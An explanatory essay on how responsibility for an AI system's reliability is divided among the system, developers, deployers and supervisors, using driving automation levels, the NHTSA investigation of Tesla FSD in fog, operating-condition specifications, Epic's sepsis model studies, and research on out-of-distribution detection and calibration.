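# Dividing responsibility for an AI system's reliability between the system and the people who run it

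## What is being divided, and why so much of it falls to people

An AI system that works well in one setting can fail in another, and often nothing in its output shows the change. Dividing responsibility for its reliability means deciding who makes sure the system is working in a setting that suits it, and who acts when it isn't. That responsibility can be divided among the system itself, the organisation that built it, the organisation that deployed it, and the person who monitors or relies on it. Doctors who use diagnostic software face this problem, and so do companies that give AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own) access to their files. Driving has the most developed vocabulary for this problem and the most evidence about it.

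### Three jobs on a foggy motorway

A car might have a feature that steers, brakes and keeps its distance on a motorway. The feature works well on a clear morning, but then the car enters fog and its cameras no longer pick out the lorry ahead.

There are now three jobs to do, and different parties can do them. The first is the task itself, driving the car. The second is noticing that the fog has made the feature unfit to drive, which either a person or a system can do. The third is the fallback, in which a person takes the wheel or the car brings itself to a safe stop. When a person takes over while the car is moving, engineers call it a handover. A system can drive very well and still have no way to tell that it should no longer be driving.

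Something close to this has happened on American roads. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the notice with which the US road safety regulator opened a defect investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" feature (FSD), lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that moved the case to a more detailed stage, lists nine. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla had added software to detect when their view had degraded. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, that software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the view, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

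NHTSA describes the problem as largely a failure to notice. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2026 letter to Tesla, the agency wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what the system could handle, or that it was their job to step in. It asked Tesla to sort reduced-visibility conditions into those the system recognises and drives through, those it recognises and hands to the driver, and those it "cannot recognize". It also asked how much time passes between the obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the disengagement. This timing matters because a warning doesn't help if it comes too late for the driver to brake. The agency has made no finding on the alleged defect, and it gave Tesla until 23 September to complete part of its reply (NHTSA, 2026).

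### From a missing check to a human supervisor

Why does the noticing so often end up with a person? The argument has three steps.

A reliability figure holds only for the system's stated operating conditions, the circumstances in which its developer designed it to work. In driving, these conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD) and include road type, speed and weather. Suppose a driving feature makes one dangerous error per million kilometres in clear weather and one per thousand kilometres in fog. If 1% of its driving is in fog, it will make about eleven errors per million kilometres, one in clear weather and ten in fog. The developer's figure of one per million would be correct for clear weather, but a buyer who applied it to all driving would underestimate the errors by a factor of about eleven.

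Self-assessment is a system's ability to judge, while running, whether it can handle its present conditions and inputs. Without it, a system's reliability figure cannot be guaranteed, because the system will keep producing steering commands (or diagnoses, or summaries) in fog just as it did in sun. An undetected departure occurs when a system leaves its operating conditions and does not detect that it has. In the example, a detector that caught nine-tenths of the foggy kilometres and passed them to a perfectly safe fallback would reduce the total from eleven errors to about two, half of them from the fog that the detector missed.

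Something outside the system must check whatever the system cannot. Either a person watches, or somebody sets limits beforehand so that the bad conditions never arise. For example, the feature may run only inside a mapped district, or the fleet may stay in the depot when the forecast is poor. Such limits work well for conditions that don't change, like the type of road, but badly for fog, which can form after the car has set out. A developer can always narrow the permitted conditions until nothing unexpected can occur, but this may leave a product that nobody wants. That is a large part of why developers so often rely on a human supervisor, a person who watches the system at work and is there to correct or stop it. Of these options, a supervisor requires the fewest sensors and restricts the system's territory the least.

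*The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*'s series on the computing profession, presents nearly the strongest version of the second step. It argues that neural networks cannot read the context in which people use them, so a network cannot detect improper use and warn the user. It recommends that designers test the network thoroughly in the context where it will work, and that people handle tasks that require awareness of context.

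This claim is too sweeping if it covers all systems. Tesla's degradation software attempts the check that the column rules out, and whole classes of driving system depend on such a check. But the argument still works as long as the check misses some departures from the conditions where the reliability figure holds. Responsibility for catching those falls to whoever is outside the system. Thorough testing doesn't remove that responsibility, because it shows a developer what the conditions are, but not whether a car is still within them on a particular morning.

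The argument shows who has the duty but not whether that person can carry it out, a limit that people who rely on the argument tend to overlook. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Phil Koopman, a writer on automated-vehicle safety, says that the safety of a supervised driving feature depends on whether the human supervisor can intervene effectively when necessary, which is "easier said than done".

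### Who does each job at driving Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International, an association of aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle engineers, publishes the best-known scheme for dividing the three jobs. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, sorts driving features into six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation, without restrictions to particular operating conditions).

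SAE International defines the "dynamic driving task" as everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination. The "fallback" is the response to a system failure or to leaving the ODD. Either a person resumes driving or the vehicle reaches a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop. SAE treats the task and the fallback as distinct functions and notes that being able to perform one does not mean being able to perform the other. The noticing appears in SAE's list of what the user and the system must each do at every level, which the law firm site Simmons Wavelength reprints.

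| | Doing the task | Noticing that conditions no longer suit the system | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 (partial automation) | Shared: the system steers, brakes and accelerates; the driver does the rest | Driver | Driver, immediately |
| Level 3 (conditional automation) | System | System, which must ask the person to take over in good time | Person in the driver's seat, on request |
| Level 4 (high automation) | System | System | System; a person may take over but need not |

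The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is better understood as moving the job of watching the road from the driver to the automation than as an improvement in driving skill. Tellis's *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables* presents work by a consortium of six carmakers that followed one situation through the levels. A car is in a traffic jam with its automation engaged when debris falls from a truck into the road, which puts the scene outside the automation's operational design domain (ODD). At Level 2 the automation does not have to recognise the problem, so the driver must be watching the road, and the design must not tempt the driver to stop watching. At Level 3 the driver is allowed to stop watching, so the sensors must detect that the car is approaching the limit of its ODD early enough for someone who was not following the traffic to take over.

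Tellis lists almost the same sensing requirements for Level 3 as for Levels 4 and 5. Level 3 lacks the ability to find a safe place to stop and get there. The amount a system must detect about its own limits therefore jumps between Levels 2 and 3, and Level 4 adds the fallback of stopping safely. A feature could drive faultlessly in clear weather for a year and still be Level 2 if its design relies on the driver to notice fog.

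The person's job also changes, from watching the road at Level 2 to responding to an alert at Level 3. Level 3 is an odd arrangement because the person is needed just when the system is about to reach its limits. Under SAE International's definition, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. If the person does not respond, the vehicle may stop in its path, though SAE counts this as a function of the vehicle and not of the automated driving system. The person must still notice faults in the vehicle itself, such as a burst tyre, and act on them. The carmakers' project had no settled method for regaining an inattentive driver's attention, and Tellis recorded that the Level 3 interface "requires invention". The project developed test methods only for Level 2.

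At Level 4 nobody in the car has any of the three jobs, but people at a company now routinely do part of what the driver used to do. J3016 provides for a "dispatching entity", which checks that each driverless vehicle is ready for service before engaging the system and may divide that work among several agents.

### What a level does not settle

The levels in the table record how a design divides the jobs between the system and the person. They don't measure how well either does its job, and SAE did not intend them to rank safety or assign liability. It wrote J3016 to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", and the document imposes no requirements on anyone. A level describes a feature while it is engaged, not a whole vehicle, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* stresses, and one car may have several features at different levels.

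In its one-page chart of the levels, SAE International (2021) describes Level 3 and Level 4 features as ones that "will not operate unless all required conditions are met". This accurately describes the role the designer has given the system, but it can be misread as a promise that the system will always judge correctly whether those conditions are met.

The fog case shows that a system's automation level does not settle who is at fault. Tesla labels FSD a partial driving automation system, which is Level 2, and NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes the driver at that level as "fully responsible for driving the vehicle". J3016 goes further by not counting a Level 2 feature's passing lapse as a system failure if the lapse comes from an inherent limit of the design. A feature that briefly loses track of a lorry in the fog may therefore not have failed in SAE's sense. NHTSA is investigating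 all the same. Under its approach, the driver's duty to watch the road does not answer whether the car told the driver enough to make that possible.

Liability is also hard to divide cleanly. Readers of J3016 infer a clear line between Levels 0 to 2, where the driver would answer for a crash, and Levels 3 to 5, where the manufacturer would. Analysts at S&P Global note that Volvo and Mercedes have endorsed that line by publicly assuming liability, but that arguments about a duty of care make any eventual judgment much harder to predict. The line is inferred from J3016's vocabulary, and courts don't have to adopt it.

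The taxonomy is nonetheless used well beyond engineering. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use J3016, and found that it is also used in the media and in decisions about which car to buy. They also found gaps between what it makes clear and what these groups understand, and between the topics it covers and the ones they need. Manufacturers can have reasons not to close these gaps. Koopman points to a strong incentive to confuse supervised automation with driverless automation. Kim and colleagues want the taxonomy revised but concede that a clearly better one is hard to propose. ISO lists the technically equivalent international version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as "to be revised".

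### Three meanings of "responsible", and the parties

Much of the confusion comes from the word "responsible", which covers at least three different things.

Role responsibility is the set of duties assigned to a person or organisation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) uses roles in this sense. It defines a role by what is expected under the design, not by what anyone actually does, so a driver who neglects to monitor the road "still has the role of driver". Causal responsibility is how much a person's or system's own contribution determined the outcome. Liability is the legal obligation to pay damages or bear a penalty.

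A person can be responsible for a decision by role while a system largely causes the outcome. The Communications of the ACM column describes an American drone strike during the withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021. According to the column, an algorithm tagged a car approaching the airport as a likely suicide bomber, and a human operator authorised the strike, which killed an innocent family. The operator reportedly had a doubt but no time to resolve it. The operator was responsible for the decision by role, but the column concludes that the algorithm's judgment effectively determined the outcome. Neither point establishes who, if anyone, is liable. Similarly, a driver in the fog may have had a duty to intervene throughout, but no usable warning until intervening could change very little.

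Four parties commonly hold these responsibilities. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, is the organisation that builds the system. The deployer puts the system to use in a particular setting. The user gives the system its task or relies on its output, and the supervisor watches it while it works. One person can have several of these roles. Someone driving their own car with a Level 2 feature is both user and supervisor, and the carmaker is the developer. In a driverless taxi, the passenger is only a user, and the taxi company is the deployer. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is its deployer. The doctor who reads the result is the user and very often also the supervisor, though she may not have been told that she has this second role.

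The term "operator" is especially ambiguous. In the drone case it means an individual at a screen, and Tellis uses it for the driver of a car. Elsewhere it means the deployer, the company that runs the service. A rule that "the operator must monitor the system" could therefore bind either one tired driver or a firm with a control room and staff working in shifts, and the firm is much more likely to notice a hazard such as fog.

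## Stating the conditions in which the system can be relied on

Somebody must decide which conditions are suitable before a driver, a fleet company or a car can detect that conditions have become unsuitable. How automated-driving engineers write these conditions down affects who has to check each one later.

### Roads, weather and traffic as a list

The international standard for such lists is ISO 34503, *Specification for operational design domain* (ISO, 2023). It draws on a British specification, PAS 1883, whose first edition shows the method most plainly because it includes units and worked examples. That edition, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), sorts the conditions of a drive into three groups. Scenery is everything that doesn't move, such as road type, lane width, gradient, surface, junctions and roadworks. Environmental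 conditions are weather, light, airborne particles and connectivity, meaning the radio and satellite links that some vehicles need to drive safely. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. ISO kept these groups. BSI, the British publisher, withdrew the 2020 edition in March 2025, and *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard.

Many of the attributes have units. Wind speed is in metres per second, averaged over a stated period, with a separate figure for gusts. Rain is in millimetres per hour, and "heavy" rain runs from 7.6 to 50. A developer who sets a rain limit must also state the period and area over which rain is measured, because rainfall can change within seconds and tens of metres. For example, the radar average for a district may be under the limit while a car there is in a downpour.

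Fog is harder to specify. Khastgir lists it among the airborne particles but gives no bands for it, so the developer has to choose a limit. He recommends stating this limit as the distance over which the air removes 95% of the light in a beam. Ordinary "visibility" describes what people can see, so it applies directly only to sensors that work at the same wavelengths as the human eye, and a radar would need its own figure.

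Conditions also depend on one another. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents a set of conditions as a set of tuples, each with one value per attribute, such as (motorway, dry, 65 mph). A vehicle is within its operating conditions when the tuple for its present situation belongs to the permitted set. Khastgir describes a system limited to 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. For that system, (motorway, dry, 65 mph) is permitted and (motorway, rain, 65 mph) is not. Rain and 65 mph are each acceptable alone, so checking weather and speed separately would not catch the violation.

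ISO concedes that no practical definition will cover every occurrence in the place where a vehicle works, so a default is needed for conditions the list leaves out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes the two defaults available in OpenODD, a format from the standards association ASAM. Restrictive mode excludes anything unlisted, and permissive mode includes it. This setting determines who is responsible for unlisted conditions. Suppose a list doesn't mention wildfire smoke. Under the restrictive default, the car should not be driving itself in smoke, and whoever let it do so has broken the conditions. Under the permissive default, the developer has claimed that the car can cope with smoke.

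ISO also distinguishes the conditions a system is designed for from the "target operational domain", the conditions in the place where someone intends to use it. For example, a car designed for dry roads may be intended for a town where it rains every other day. Before deployment, the developer's list of conditions should be compared with the conditions in that place.

### Three questions for each condition

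A detailed list of conditions can still be useless for dividing responsibility. For each condition, someone needs to ask whether anyone can measure it, who can observe it while the system is in use, and what happens when it stops holding.

PAS 1883 partly settles how to divide responsibility. Under Khastgir's rules, the automated system monitors the conditions, although a safety operator or dispatcher may do so in a trial. If a condition is about to stop being met, the system may slow down, switch to a reduced mode, bring the vehicle to a safe stop or, at Level 3, ask the driver to take over. At Levels 1 and 2, drivers should not be able to switch the feature on outside its conditions. But both PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 leave monitoring requirements out of their scope, so neither specifies how well the system or a person must monitor the conditions.

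The table below applies the three questions to a short worked example of Khastgir's from the Capri project, which ran an off-road trial of automated vehicles at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The example doesn't include a checker or a response for any of its conditions, so the last two columns add them, based on the general rules of PAS 1883 and what it would take to observe each condition.

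| Condition | Can anyone measure it? | Who can observe it? | What happens if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared space only, no public roads | Yes, on a map | Deployer, before use | Redraw the route |
| No potholes, ruts or loose surface | Yes, by inspection | Deployer, before use | Repair the path or avoid it |
| Wind up to 15 m/s | Yes, once the averaging period is fixed | System, with a feed from a wind gauge | Stop, or stay parked |
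| Rain up to 10 mm/h | Yes, once the period and area are fixed | System, with a feed from a rain gauge | Slow down or stop |
| Light or moderate snowfall | By eye: visibility of at least 0.5 km | Supervisor only | Supervisor stops the vehicle |
| Standing water in "small depths only" | No, because no depth is given | Supervisor only, by guesswork | Supervisor stops the vehicle |

The deployer can settle the first two conditions before anyone boards, although the path needs reinspecting from time to time. The system can check wind and rain if somebody fits the gauges or connects it to a weather service. But the example gives no averaging period for the wind and no period or area for the rain, although the main text of the same document requires them. It is therefore unclear whether a gust of 18 m/s would count as a breach if the ten-minute average was 12 m/s.

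The supervisor has to judge snowfall because PAS 1883 grades it by how far a person can see. Khastgir explains that snowfall rates are hard to measure directly, and that how fast snow builds up on surfaces may cause more of the trouble. Grading by visibility is a reasonable way to handle this, but a trial without a person on site has nobody to apply the limit.

### Conditions nobody can check, and conditions that cover everything

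The limit on standing water has a common fault, which is that nobody can check it. Two careful supervisors could look at the same puddle and disagree about whether it was small, and after an accident it would be easy to decide that it had been too deep. The fault can also get worse as people copy the document. Khastgir prints the Capri conditions twice, as a checklist and as sentences. The checklist allows only small depths of standing water and lying snow, while the sentences allow both without mentioning depth. Someone who worked from the sentences would think the vehicle was cleared for water of any depth. With a limit in centimetres and a marked post beside the path, the deployer could check the water each morning.

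The opposite fault is to state a condition so broad that every situation formally meets it. For example, a manual might permit a driving feature on all roads in all weather, provided that the driver stays attentive and takes over whenever necessary. If the car then hits a lorry in fog, the only condition that can have failed is the one about the driver. The developer can market the feature for use anywhere while leaving the user responsible for every failure.

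A developer can list broad operating conditions, since a system may really work in most weather, but should have tested everything the list permits. ISO requires a comparison between the test scenarios and the operating conditions, which should expose a claim of "all weather" that rests on tests in sunshine. As another safeguard, PAS 1883 requires anyone who states a general condition to comply with every specific condition under it, mentioned or not. A developer who writes only "environmental conditions: all" has therefore also claimed that the system works in fog, ice crystals and volcanic ash.

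It would also help to specify the person's abilities. Khastgir leaves the human driver and the dispatcher out of the operating conditions, though he expects them to respect the limits. By contrast, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes an "operational envelope" for ships, proposed by Rødseth and colleagues, that includes the crew's capabilities and the fallbacks as well as the surroundings. Under this approach, "the driver stays attentive" would have to become a testable claim, such as how many seconds a driver needs to take over.

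### The same list for a hospital

Outside driving, the attributes have other names. For medical software, they include the intended purpose, such as flagging patients for a doctor to look at, and the patient population, such as adults only or emergency patients only. They also include the equipment the software depends on, such as a type of scanner or a laboratory that returns blood results quickly, and the format of the hospital's records, because hospitals record the same thing in different ways.

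The three questions apply here too. The software can check a patient's age in the record. The hospital can check before use that its laboratory codes match the software's. Often only the doctor can see that a patient is unlike those the developer had in mind, for instance because chemotherapy has already altered the blood results the software reads.

Epic Systems' sepsis model shows how much can depend on conditions that nobody stated clearly. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and more than half of US hospitals use Epic's record software. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.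 Hundreds of hospitals then used it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

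At the study's alert threshold, a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis (7% of all cases) whom staff had not promptly treated with antibiotics, the group an early warning could have helped most. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but raised even more alerts. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is better evidence that the model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

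Different patients explain only part of the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, attributes it to how Epic defined success. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Under those definitions, a model can score well by picking up on doctors' existing suspicions. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. The two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, but Singh did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

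The claimed figure therefore depended on an unstated condition, that a clinician might already suspect sepsis. An early warning is most useful before anyone does. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports later work at the same university that used only data from before the patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. On that data, the model did no better than chance.

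The model's performance also depended on the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Across the published tests of this first version, AUROC ran from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could not have told from Epic's figures where in that range it would fall, and it was unlikely to find out from anyone else. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that the tool did not need Food and Drug Administration review, and that no formal system tracked its performance from site to site.

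### What changed, and what a hospital has to test for itself

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and a current consensus definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, and hospital systems can adjust it to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. It was clearly better than the old version, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. Yet in August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used the old version, while 95 used the new one for real-time prediction.

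The improvement did not remove the need for local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Even with the threshold set for each site, only 13% to 26% of patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. All four health systems had tuned the model to their own data, so the results don't show what happens at a hospital that skips that step.

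The new version does come with one condition that satisfies all three questions. Epic advises against relying on a score from the first hour of a patient's visit if no blood count is available. Anyone can tell from the record whether there is a blood count, the software can check this by itself, and staff can respond by disregarding the score. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, met the criteria for sepsis within that first hour and without a blood count. Because the condition is written down, the hospital knows in advance that its staff must manage without the model for those patients.

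Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, shows what testing by a deployer involves. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, first matched each of the model's inputs to the group's own records. Where a record gave no oxygen delivery, they had the model assume that the patient was breathing ordinary room air. That is reasonable only if staff leave the field blank for patients on room air, which an outside developer can't be expected to know. They trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters, then ran it silently for nearly six months in 2024, scoring every adult patient every 15 minutes without showing clinicians the scores. Alerts can change what doctors do, a problem that Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their own data, and a silent run avoids this.

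Over 198,494 encounters, the model reached an AUROC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other official definitions. Its performance also differed greatly between groups of patients. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and a model can fairly easily rank a patient with sepsis above someone well enough to leave. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, AUROC fell to 0.75, so a ward doctor who relied on the overall figure of 0.89 would trust the model too much.

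Few deployers can do all this. The group's two smallest hospitals had 11,215 encounters between them during the study. At that rate, one of them alone would need about twenty years to collect 250,000. Small hospitals will have to rely on evidence from larger ones, which treat different patients, so they most need the developer to state the conditions well.

### Why a general-purpose model has no such list

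Large language models, which can write, summarise, translate and program on request, have some measurable limits, such as the length of text they accept. But nobody has written a list of operating conditions for them like the one for a motorway feature, and neglect is only part of the reason.

Operating conditions depend on the task. Khastgir could choose rain, light and lane width because the task was driving, and engineers know roughly what makes driving hard. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether the next user wants a poem, a contract or a drug dose. Each of these is difficult for different reasons, and a model can be much more likely to get one request right than another that looks almost the same. Length, language and file type are easy to measure, but they predict a model's errors far less well than fog predicts a camera's.

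It is also harder to tell when the model has failed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, propose surrounding unreliable AI components with simpler guards that catch their errors while the system runs. They note that this strategy depends on well-defined requirements, because without them a guard can't recognise an error. For general-purpose AI, they put much more weight on resilience, which means recovering after a failure, than they do for AI built for specific functions. They consider this emphasis appropriate where some failures are acceptable and people can learn as they go, which would exclude drug doses.

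A deployer can recover part of the list by narrowing the task. A hospital might use a language model only to summarise discharge letters, in English, from its own record system, for a doctor who has the original open beside the summary. The software or the hospital can check each of those limits, and the hospital can test the model on a few hundred old letters before anyone relies on it. For an AI agent, permissions can enforce some of the limits. The deployer is then stating the conditions in place of the developer, and knows the setting well but knows much less about how the model was made. If the deployer doesn't state them either, and gives staff a chat window with a warning to check the answers, the conditions are as broad as in the imaginary car manual, and the user is again responsible for every failure.

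## Testing whether the system notices that its conditions no longer hold

After someone sets a limit on the fog or rain a car can drive in, something still has to detect the fog or rain while the car is moving. Developers can build this kind of self-assessment in many ways, from comparing a rain gauge reading with a threshold to asking a language model whether it can do a task. Any of these methods can miss a departure from the operating conditions or raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. A test has to count both errors, because a detector that raised an alarm constantly would never miss a departure.

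### Checking the conditions and the sensors

The simplest method is a rule that compares a value with a stated limit and triggers a response if the value is outside it. A shuttle can use a map to stay inside its permitted district, and hospital software can check whether a patient's record contains a blood count. Engineers can test a rule almost completely by feeding in values on either side of the limit and confirming the response. Rules fail when the value is wrong or late, or when nobody wrote a rule for the condition, such as smoke when the only limit is on rain.

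A sensor-degradation check examines the sensor's output instead of the weather. Software can look for blurred edges, patches washed out by low sun, or part of the picture that stays the same while the car moves, which suggests dirt on the lens. Such a check can catch causes that nobody listed, since fog, dust and smoke all reduce contrast. But the software can't determine how the scene would look on a clear day. An empty road on a grey morning also has little contrast, so an image in which dust hides a lorry may look much like an image of that empty road.

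A system can detect that a sensor has become unreliable by comparing it with other kinds of sensor. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, built a software copilot for short passenger flights over cities and ran it in a flight simulator. Tall buildings can make GPS unreliable, so the copilot compares the GPS position with positions from a laser scanner and from motion sensors. If GPS disagrees with the other two, the copilot works out the position without GPS and tells the pilot, who can accept or reject that conclusion. The team proved, for a formal model of the aircraft and pilot, that the system will not switch sensors if the pilot disagrees. The model assumes that the pilot answers the warning, and the team left late or missing answers to future work.

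Comparing sensors works only if they don't fail together. Eight cameras in the same fog will agree with one another. It also works only for what the sensors measure. In a second scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, and the pilot notices it. All three position sensors could be right, and the landing would still be unsafe.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that the simple guards they recommend may themselves need machine learning. A guard for a self-driving car has to locate the other vehicles, which is difficult without machine learning, so it can fail in the same fog as the system it protects. They suggest building guards in layers that use different methods, ending in conventionally engineered components whose behaviour engineers understand fully. A plain radar that measures the distance to whatever is ahead would be closer to such a component than a second neural network processing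 the same images.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to work without a list of conditions. The detector estimates whether a new input resembles the examples in the developer's large training set. If it doesn't, the system should treat its own answer as unreliable. This method seems suited to conditions nobody thought of, and researchers have tried many versions of it.

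An early method uses the confidence that an image classifier already produces. The classifier gives each possible label a score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that the top percentage tends to be lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. A developer can therefore set a threshold and treat any image whose top percentage falls below it as unfamiliar. But this tendency allows many exceptions, some of which have a mathematical cause.

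Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) explained that cause in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem*. A ReLU network is a common kind of neural network whose units leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear formula that gives label *k* the score *v_k · x + a_k*, where *x* is the input and *v_k* and *a_k* are fixed numbers for that pattern.

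Multiplying an input by a growing number *t* moves it ever further from the training data. A network has only finitely many on-off patterns, so beyond some distance the pattern stops changing. From there on, the gap between the scores of labels *k* and *l* is *t(v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l)*, which grows linearly with *t*. The percentages depend exponentially on these gaps. With two labels, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 20 gives more than 99.9999%. Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the network, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction. This confidence comes from linear extrapolation, since the network had no training data that far out.

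The theorem concerns inputs at unlimited distance, but a camera's pixels have minimum and maximum values, so the theorem doesn't prove that a driving system will be confident in fog. It does show that such a network's confidence can't be relied on to fall by itself as inputs become stranger. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on images of noise, which made the networks much less confident on unfamiliar images in tests. The theorem still applies to the retrained networks because they have the same structure.

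Another approach is to model the training data and estimate how probable a new input is. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher probability to the house numbers than to photographs of the kind they were trained on, so a probability threshold would have failed to exclude the house numbers.

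Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes an experiment in which four black and white stickers on a stop sign led a vision algorithm to read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, although the scene was ordinary to a person. Conversely, a car in an unusual colour may be far from anything in the training data and present no difficulty. A detector that responds to every novelty will raise many false alarms.

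More data and a better algorithm cannot always solve this problem. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers a learner that sees only familiar examples and must then classify those correctly while rejecting unfamiliar ones. The problem is "learnable" if, given enough familiar examples, the learner gets arbitrarily close to the best result its type of model could achieve, whatever the unfamiliar examples turn out to be. The paper proves that this is impossible in several settings, including when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

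Overlap between normal and changed conditions causes trouble because the right decision depends on information missing from the training data. Suppose a slightly hazy picture could come from either a clear day or the start of a fog bank. Whether the system should reject it depends on how common fog banks are and how they look. Training data made up only of clear-day pictures contains no information about either, so two places could supply identical training data but require opposite decisions.

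The paper also identified conditions under which learning is possible, and argued that some practical problems meet them. Some detectors can therefore still be useful, but a developer who claims that one will work has to specify which kinds of unfamiliar input it will detect. That requires much of the list that the method was supposed to replace. A test on snow and house numbers is evidence only about those inputs. Cummings doubts the usual remedy of collecting more examples of whatever went wrong, because each new sensor and each new set of conditions needs more data.

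### Putting a number on the uncertainty

A system can estimate its chance of being wrong instead of sorting inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. These estimates are calibrated if they match how often the system is wrong. For example, a calibrated system is wrong in 10% of the cases where it estimates a 10% chance of being wrong.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that modern image classifiers were badly overconfident, and that dividing all the scores by a single well-chosen number corrected most of the overconfidence. The developer picks that number using a set of test cases, and the correction holds for cases like those. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) distorted images by increasing amounts, for example with blur and noise, and found that calibration worsened with the distortion. A system's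 stated confidence may therefore be accurate in clear weather but too high in fog.

Calibration is also an average, so a useless system can be well calibrated. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospital stays in the Michigan study of Epic's model. A program that gave every stay a 7% risk would have been perfectly calibrated, but it could not have shown doctors which patients were more likely to have sepsis.

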